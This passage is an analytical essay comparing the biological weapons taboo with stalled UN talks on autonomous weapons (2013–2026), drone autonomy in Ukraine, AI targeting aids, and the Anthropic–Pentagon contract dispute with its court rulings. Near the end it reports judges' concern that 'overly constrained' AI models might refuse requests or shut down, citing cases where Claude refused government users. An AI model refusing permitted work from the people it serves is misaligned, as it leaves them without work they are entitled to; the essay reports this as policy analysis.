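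Some of Bentley's other evidence is also weak. The Convention calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but Soviet diplomats accepted that phrase shortly before their government decided to expand its programme. The Cold War chapters of her book cover the American programme, allegations from the Korean War, Nixon's renunciation and the Convention. The book has no chapter on the Soviet, Iraqi or South African programmes, which the taboo failed to prevent.

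The American decision on toxins supports her account better, because officials worried about how the public would react. On her definition, that worry counts as evidence of stigma even if the officials felt no disgust themselves, because stigma is social rejection, which people can fear without sharing the feeling behind it. Kissinger's staff reasoned similarly when they rejected using incapacitating agents against a poor country because of the political consequences.

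Cross and Carus themselves supply what may be the best evidence for the taboo. They concede that the almost universal wish to hide these programmes suggests that norms are an important influence. The point goes further than they take it. Secrecy rules out deterrence, and they say that the Convention's near-universal membership makes an openly declared biological deterrent untenable. Secrecy also gets in the way of the science. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar writing in Paxton and Yassif's collection, argues that covert programmes separate their scientists from one another, although scientists acquire the necessary skills by working together openly. The weapons are therefore less useful partly because they are taboo. (Only partly, since governments hid these programmes for ordinary military reasons long before the Convention.)

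Cross and Carus also list the political consequences of breaking norms among the things leaders weigh when deciding whether to build the weapons. If those consequences count as part of a weapon's utility, the two sides are partly disagreeing about how to classify the same factor. They would still disagree about whether the norms would hold if a state discovered a truly useful biological weapon. Bentley grants that more precise weapons could erode the taboo but thinks it pessimistic to expect this. Cross and Carus say that the norms remain intact mainly because the weapons are of so little use, which implies that a useful one would seriously strain them.

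Assassination is the nearest thing to a test of these explanations, because secrecy and delay both help a murderer. Several states have broken the norm this way, though covertly. According to Cross and Carus, the assassins have always used toxins, and there is only one known case in which anyone considered an infectious agent. Bentley could take this as a sign that disease carries a special horror even among people willing to poison their opponents, but toxins are also quicker and surer than infectious agents.

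Both views may be partly right. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker explained Nixon's renunciation by strategy and politics, but thought moral repugnance had played a key role in making states reluctant to use the weapons. Ed Regis, whose book he was reviewing, dismissed repugnance. Regis also dismissed two common arguments that the weapons had little military use. The danger of infecting one's own side hardly applies to an attack by long-range bombers or missiles, and armies used gas heavily in the First World War although it depended on the weather just as much as biological weapons do. He thought the real drawback was that disease offers no immediate display of force to make an enemy surrender. Tucker replied that a silent threat might be more terrifying, and mentioned Gulf War veterans who had found the prospect of an Iraqi biological attack one of the most stressful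 parts of the war. Regis's point about gas is a useful warning that an army that wants a weapon badly enough will put up with a good deal of unreliability.

### Taboos on gas and nuclear weapons

Research on other weapons gives some idea of what a taboo can do. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) traces the special status of gas to the Hague peace conference of 1899. *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (McCauley and Payne, 2010) draws on Price to show how unusual the Hague ban was. The delegates mostly judged new weapons by how armies used them, but they prohibited gas shells outright before anyone had fired one in battle. Normally the people who denounce a new weapon are its victims, or rivals who don't have it.

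Low utility is a poor explanation for the 1899 ban on gas because nobody could have known then whether gas would be useful, although a weapon that does not exist yet is easy to give up. The ban failed in the First World War, when gas injured about 1.3 million people and killed more than 90,000, by McCauley and Payne's figures. Public disgust after the war helped bring about the Geneva Protocol. Price argues that the prohibition survived being broken, and that soldiers and the public never came to see gas as an ordinary weapon. That may well be true, but for seventy years the prohibition did not persuade the United States to give up its stockpile.

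Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) follows American decisions about nuclear weapons from Hiroshima to the 1991 Gulf War. She finds that officials came to regard using them as out of the question, even against enemies that had none. Since nobody doubts the power of nuclear weapons, this is probably the best evidence that a taboo can restrain a state by itself. But the restraint applies to use, and the United States kept thousands of warheads throughout. Americans in the 1970s felt some revulsion at gas, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, but their government completely gave up only biological weapons, which its armed forces valued least.

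Survey experiments suggest that public revulsion at a weapon weakens when the weapon looks useful. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb, and varied how likely a nuclear or a conventional strike was to succeed. Most people preferred the conventional strike when the two were equally likely to work, but support for the nuclear strike rose steeply as its advantage grew. This is close to what Cross and Carus would predict. However, the respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and an official who has to answer to allies, lawyers and Congress may feel more constrained. The experiment was also about nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show whether disease provokes a disgust that is harder to overcome.

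### Two superpowers, opposite choices

The hardest fact to reconcile with the utility explanation is that the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union decided two years later to build far more. Both had huge nuclear arsenals, and their scientists knew much the same biology. If a weapon's usefulness depended only on its technical properties and the state's other weapons, the two governments should have reached similar conclusions.

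There is so little trace of a Soviet doctrine that if the Soviet Union had a military need the United States did not, its planners either never wrote it down or hid it very well. Soviet officials may also have been judging the weapons that genetics might produce, while Nixon's were judging the ones in the bunkers at Pine Bluff. This probably mattered, but the Soviet judgment of the weapons' usefulness then depended on a forecast from scientists who wanted money for their laboratories. Kissinger's case for keeping the toxin option also rested on what the weapons might become, and Nixon rejected it.

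The American and Soviet armed forces were both lukewarm about biological weapons. That indifference helped to end the American programme, because Kissinger, who had no stake in it, could make an admiral explain what the weapons were for, and Congress could refuse to fund it. In the Soviet Union, nobody outside a small circle of officials could ask what the weapons were for.

Cross and Carus come close to saying this. They write that internal politics, bureaucratic interests and perceptions of threat were the main forces behind the few large military programmes, including the American and Soviet ones. One would expect military usefulness to matter most in those programmes. Cross and Carus also cite research showing that the SS worked on biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders.

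American opinion of the weapons also rose and fell without much change in the weapons themselves. Interest grew during the Korean War and again early in John F. Kennedy's presidency, when officials wanted options for limited wars. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in Paxton and Yassif's collection, the programme ran for 27 years and cost an estimated $700 million, but produced only a small arsenal of bombs and no missile to deliver the agents. If opinion had depended on results, the programme should have faced serious questions well before 1969.

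A weapon's utility is therefore better understood as a judgement that particular institutions make. When the armed forces don't much want a weapon, a state loses little by giving it up, but someone without a stake in the programme still has to ask what it is for and have the power to act on the answer. This conclusion rests on one comparison between two countries that differed in almost everything else. Britain fits it only loosely, because nobody there confronted the supporters of the biological bomb, although a committee that reviewed all defence research had to weigh the bomb against other projects.

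### How the causes combined

In the American case, different causes mattered at different stages. Scandal and stigma put the weapons on the agenda, and diplomacy added to the pressure. During the review, Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government's position stayed unsettled, according to the U.S. State Department's list of documents. The weapons' low military utility then accounted for most of the decision, and scientists presented that argument in a form officials could use. Stigma mattered again where the military case for giving something up was weaker, such as with incapacitating agents and toxins.

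Nixon's secret order shows how officials handled the stigma, and it made Laird's worry about the label presidential policy. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, the first provision abolishes the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and requires officials to refer to the two programmes separately. The provisions on the weapons themselves come later.

The treaty then made the decision harder to reverse, because restarting openly would have meant withdrawing from it. After 1975, low utility and stigma both gave the United States reason to keep the programme closed, so we cannot tell from the American record which of them kept it closed.

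Britain ended its offensive work without a scandal and did not resume it in the more than ten years before there was any treaty. In Iraq, sanctions and inspectors forced the government to consider giving up its weapons and largely decided the outcome. Stigma led the Soviet, Iraqi and South African governments to hide their weapons and lie about them, but it did not make any of them stop their programs.

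McCauley and Payne think this is the danger of relying on a taboo. They follow the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that arms control should limit the capabilities that make war more likely, because nobody can be sure of another state's intentions. In their view, the talks on inspections failed and left a regime that condemns using biological weapons but lets states keep suspicious capabilities, so rivals assume the worst. The Soviet record supports their claim that states could keep such capabilities. It gives less support to the claim that rivals assume the worst, since Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme for years. Their remedy of limiting capabilities also runs into the difficulty of inspecting biology.

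### Counterfactuals and the number of cases

The documents give good support to some claims about what would otherwise have happened. Laird and Kissinger both cited public concern when they asked for the review, so without the scandals it would probably not have started in the spring of 1969. It might have started a few months later, because Britain submitted its draft treaty that July and Washington needed to respond. The papers on toxins also make it fairly clear that the November 1969 announcement mattered to the next decision.

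It seems likely that Nixon would have kept at least some offensive biological research if the Joint Chiefs had fought for biological weapons as hard as they fought for gas, because he kept the gas even though it had angered the public more. The evidence for this is indirect. What the United States or Britain would have done without nuclear weapons is less clear. Canada gave up biological weapons without a nuclear force of its own, but it was allied with two countries that had one.

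A little evidence suggests that inspections would have changed Soviet behaviour. In 1986, the prospect of foreign inspectors led the Politburo to plan the destruction of its stockpiles, though not of the rest of the programme. Judging by its other arms talks, Moscow probably would not have signed a treaty with inspections in 1972, but this is a guess.

Tucker's belief that many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own is also a guess. One document suggests that what powerful governments say about a weapon can influence others. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy biological weapons were to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes this in Paxton and Yassif's collection to argue that officials should stress how difficult the weapons are.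 But a terrorist group's reaction is weak evidence of how a government would react.

All of this rests on very few cases. Paxton and Yassif's introduction reports an earlier count by Carus of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. He judged that 23 had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 never had one. Historians have extensive internal papers on the decisions to stop for only two of the 23, the United States and Britain. They have a partial set for the Soviet Union's last years.

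Case selection also matters, because a taboo might have its greatest effect on governments that never considered the weapons at all. Those governments leave no memoranda explaining why they did nothing, so comparing only programmes that existed will tend to understate the role of stigma. It will also understate the role of low utility in countries where the idea seemed too impractical to write down.

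## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Most governments that voluntarily gave up biological weapons had armed forces with little interest in them, but armies do want autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on these weapons for more than a decade. Most of the governments taking part now favour a binding treaty or are open to one, but in November 2026 the participants still could not agree to start negotiating it.

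### A forum where any state can say no

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty itself restricts very little, but its parties add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. There are five so far (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Magnus Løvold's newsletter is the most detailed public account of the 2026 talks, but it is partisan, because he works for Lex International Fund, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

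The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can stop a new protocol. The parties adopted the last one, on explosives left behind after wars, in 2003. Campaigners prefer to cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed before any army had used such lasers in battle. Armies gave up little under the ban, because they kept the lasers they use to aim bombs and measure distances.

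### From the first talks to the General Assembly

The CCW's parties put autonomous weapons on their agenda at the end of 2013, and experts began meeting the next year. By 2018, according to Asymmetric Dialogue's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018), campaigners counted 26 countries that wanted a complete ban. Many of them pressed for formal negotiations to begin in 2019. The United States and Russia refused, and the experts could recommend only more talks. Arms Control Today's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* describes the same result at the parties' annual meeting that November.

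In 2019 the parties agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should also consider the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, and should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology. The principles are not binding, and they leave open how much control a person must have over an attack. Both sides could therefore accept them and keep arguing, with opponents of a treaty citing the principle that existing law applies and supporters citing the one on human responsibility.

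The parties hold a larger meeting, called a review conference, every five years. The one in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents.

Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote but are not binding. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among those against. The United States voted for that resolution and for another in 2024, but voted against one in 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to begin negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*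 (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

### The September report

Meanwhile the CCW's experts had been drafting a list of elements that an agreement might contain, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. They settled the list in early September 2026. Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, reported this in the Swiss press as a first success. Løvold reports that American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened provisions that most others supported. Someone familiar with the talks described this to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Both accounts can be true, because the group could not agree on anything without the consent of its most reluctant members.

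Two proposals followed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They left the negotiators to decide what it should prohibit. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the November conference, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

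### Five days in November

When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Diplomats had predicted this in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The procedural dispute delayed the agenda and left supporters with less than their full five days.

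By the middle of the week the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had published its count, under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The title slightly overstates support, because the 98 include states that were merely open to negotiating such an instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The 163 votes in New York are a higher count because they were for negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding, and were drawn from the whole UN membership.

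Some states in the majority wanted little from a treaty. China, for example, expressed support or willingness, but in a 2022 working paper it had defined the autonomous weapons it would ban very narrowly. To be banned, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to switch off once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a state could sign a treaty with that definition and keep the weapons it is building.

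Schialer's proposal for a binding protocol had majority backing early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed:

| When | What the text asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with the choices in brackets |
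| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

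In treaty diplomacy, states that "negotiate" a text expect to sign it, but they can "elaborate" one without that expectation. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 2:00 a.m. the draft no longer promised a binding treaty, but Russia still objected to the verb "negotiate" and to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The other delegations gave up both, and the conference closed shortly before 5:00 a.m.

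The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. States will not decide until then whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and they will again need consensus. The present American administration will still be in office, unless the decision slips into 2029.

### What each side said

The United States wants voluntary norms. Like Russia, it argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, since attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm whatever weapon they use. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), on the previous review conference, notes that American officials have also argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise. If software identifies a tank more reliably than a tired soldier watching poor video, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

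The precision argument depends on evidence that hardly anyone outside the armed forces has. The argument from existing law is weaker, because it would have counted equally against every existing CCW protocol. The law of war already applied to blinding lasers and booby traps, and governments still found it useful to write specific rules for them.

Russia added that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It kept returning to procedure, and diplomats told the *Guardian* that it was filibustering while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), it contained no Russian reply. Løvold blames both governments. He argues that the United States also got what it had wanted beforehand, a process with no firm outcome in which it keeps a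 veto. That seems right, though Russia forced the last changes to the text.

Supporters of a treaty replied that the law of war assumes a person who judges each attack. When nobody chose the target, it is hard to say who broke the law if the machine hits a bus. Brazil's delegate told the conference that these were "not weapons of the future". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months and dismissed an American proposal to spend five years on a mandate.

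Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, defended the result. Its foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), and Switzerland held that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty (ABC News 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

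The consensus rule only partly explains the deadlock. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions went outside the CCW and wrote their own treaties, in 1997 and 2008, without the largest military powers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, and Løvold thinks they now must. They have hesitated partly because such a treaty would not bind the states doing most to develop the weapons. At the Geneva talks, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

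### What autonomy does in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows most clearly why armed forces want autonomy. Both sides rely on small explosive drones that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. The enemy tries to jam the radio link. Even without jamming, the signal often fades as the drone drops towards the target and hills or buildings block it, so the pilot loses control in the last few hundred metres. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month.

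The usual remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers until impact. Because the pilot chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition above, though it continues the attack after losing contact with the pilot.

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 or 20 per cent to about 70 or 80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. This is a field estimate, and nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison. The starting figure may also be too low. In another 2025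 study, Watling and Reynolds found that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukraine's piloted explosive drones reached their targets. From that starting point, autonomous navigation would multiply hits by about two to four, which is still a very large gain from adding software and a small computer.

Armies can also avoid jamming by steering drones through a cable. From 2024 Russia made wide use of drones that unspool a thin optical fibre and need no radio link, and Ukraine followed. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but the pilot keeps control to the end. Fibre removes much of the case for autonomy that rests on jamming, but it doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, since each drone still needs one. A weapon that finds its own targets would let one soldier launch dozens, and this is the main military argument for going beyond terminal guidance.

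Few forces seem to have gone that far. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode. Some older weapons also fit the definition, such as Israel's Harpy, which loiters over an area and dives on radar transmitters. By November 2026, campaigners said armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few places, and ABC News reported that there had been no widespread rollout. Løvold also mentions reports from August 2026 of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons.

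These claims are hard to check because an observer who sees a drone hit a car cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the car. The same aircraft may work either way, depending on its software.

### Systems that suggest targets

Much of the public alarm concerns targeting aids, which sort through surveillance data and propose people or buildings to attack. An officer approves the proposal, and an ordinary aircraft may then carry out the strike. These systems are not autonomous weapons, so a protocol limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most of them.

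AI systems that help people choose targets have probably influenced far more killing so far than autonomous weapons have. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of that war. According to press investigations, the military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If a hundred officers shared that work, each would have six minutes per decision.

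In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published an account by intelligence officers of a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied that a machine identified militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Because the officers were anonymous, outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but if their account is accurate, human approval was close to a formality.

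It is therefore hard to tell the two technologies apart by asking whether a person was involved. A Ukrainian pilot who locks a drone onto a tank has looked at the tank, while an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has barely examined the target, yet the drone is closer to an autonomous weapon. Campaigners tend to treat the two together. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots spoke of autonomous weapons "including AI in the targeting cycle". Laird worried in 1969 that the label "CBW" let anger about one weapon spread to another, and the label "killer robots" may do the same. Here, however, the public is angry about systems that the proposed treaty might not cover.

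### What the public thinks

Public opinion seems to be firmly against autonomous weapons when pollsters ask about them in general terms. Ipsos surveyed adults in 28 countries around the end of 2020 for Stop Killer Robots and found that 61 per cent opposed using fully autonomous weapons, while 21 per cent were in favour. About two thirds of the opponents said that letting machines kill crossed a moral line. In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published a poll by the survey company Dynata in which 94 per cent of British respondents backed an international treaty to control AI weapons. According to Løvold, the French and German results were similar. A treaty "to control" weapons is easy to support because it could mean anything from a ban to a code of conduct, so the Ipsos figure is probably the better guide to how many people oppose the weapons themselves.

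Experiments suggest that public opinion is less settled. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz (2016) gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information before asking for their views. People who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons became significantly more supportive of the United States developing them. In a second experiment, support for using the weapons rose when they would protect American troops.

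In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined whether the performance of autonomous weapons affects public attitudes toward them. They asked a large sample of Americans about autonomous drones and drones flown by people, and varied the information about which made more mistakes. Attitudes depended strongly on which drones were described as more error-prone. They found only limited evidence that people opposed the weapons out of concern for the victims' dignity, the objection closest to a taboo.

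Press, Sagan and Valentino found much the same about nuclear weapons. All these respondents were Americans answering hypothetical questions, and people elsewhere may react differently. But Ukrainians already live with both conditions that raised support, an enemy that has drones and software that hits more often, and their government has reason to consider military need as well as principle. In Geneva, Ukraine was still among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, so a state that needs these weapons can also back some rules on them.

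Stigma can also weaken after a treaty is in force. Before the November conference, the Swiss journalist Burkhalter pointed to the recent withdrawal of several countries from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all longtime members, decided to leave in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

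## AI developers and scientists who oppose military uses

While governments in Geneva have failed to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, some of the people who build AI have tried to restrict its military uses themselves, through open letters, staff protests and, in one case, a company's refusal to change a contract. In the 1960s Meselson and other scientists helped officials give up biological weapons, which the armed forces hardly wanted, whereas the armed forces that AI campaigners face want the technology and can buy it from several companies.

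### Letters and protests, 2015 to 2025

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory. They compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons. They granted that autonomous weapons could spare the owner's soldiers, but argued that because the weapons would need no rare materials, they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. Meselson had made much the same argument about germ weapons in 1963. The letter gave campaigners at the UN talks some scientific authority, but no government is known to have given up a weapon because of it.

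Google's employees had a more immediate effect. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

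The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In 2024 Palantir, a data analysis company, won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. The employees' influence over Google also faded. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, defended the new version in a blog post with a colleague, James Manyika, arguing that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should win.

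### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went further than a petition. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the later dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Many of the facts she treats as undisputed come from statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not rebut.

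Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but do not seem to have prohibited systems that suggest targets for an officer to approve. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

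In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave a different reason for each. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. In a public statement in February, he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On autonomous weapons, he said that Claude was not reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. He also said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon make them reliable. He therefore objected to using present models in these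 weapons, whereas the 2015 letter objected to the weapons themselves.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

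The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide, and Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government. But the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting the two prohibitions if it didn't want these uses, and Anthropic would have lost little by dropping the prohibitions if the law already ruled the uses out. Both sides probably cared because the law allows some of these uses and the government can change its own policies.

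### The deadline and the label

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), had ordered in January that every AI contract include "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply the government under the Defense Production Act.

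Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

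Congress created the supply-chain power so that the Pentagon could quickly shut suspect suppliers out of sensitive computer systems, mainly to prevent foreign sabotage. Hegseth used two laws that grant this power, one that Congress drafted in 2010 and one from 2018, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

### What rival companies agreed to

Other companies quickly took the work. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the all-lawful-uses standard, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI also kept its own safety software running and said the contract held the Pentagon to the rules in force at the time. After criticism, it added wording against deliberately using its models for domestic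 surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked.

Amodei had a commercial reason to belittle OpenAI, a rival. OpenAI did obtain written language on both subjects, but its clause on weapons forbids only what existing rules already forbid, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that did not depend on those rules. In April, the press reported that Google had signed a classified contract for "any lawful government purpose", after hundreds of its employees had urged it not to.

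In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest was due to follow by October.

### Two courts and two laws

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, violating its First Amendment right to free speech. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Hegseth had announced the label. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the company had no access to Claude once the military installed it.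 The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found this hard to believe because the government was still negotiating with the company. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

Anthropic's challenge to the label under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the label while the case continued, weighing one company's financial losses against the military's need to control its AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2010 law refers to sabotage by an "adversary", but the majority read the 2018 law as covering any person who manipulates a product to deny its function. Judge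 Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority also responded to the point about access, noting that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make important operations fail. The judges could point to cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, although in one of them the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version.

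Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The September ruling did not overturn Lin's, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for its punishment, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Hegseth's announcement condemned both the refusal and the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which gives Lin's view some support. The majority may still be right that Anthropic would have lost its military contracts over the refusal alone, but it is harder to see why the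 refusal would have led to a ban on unrelated business.

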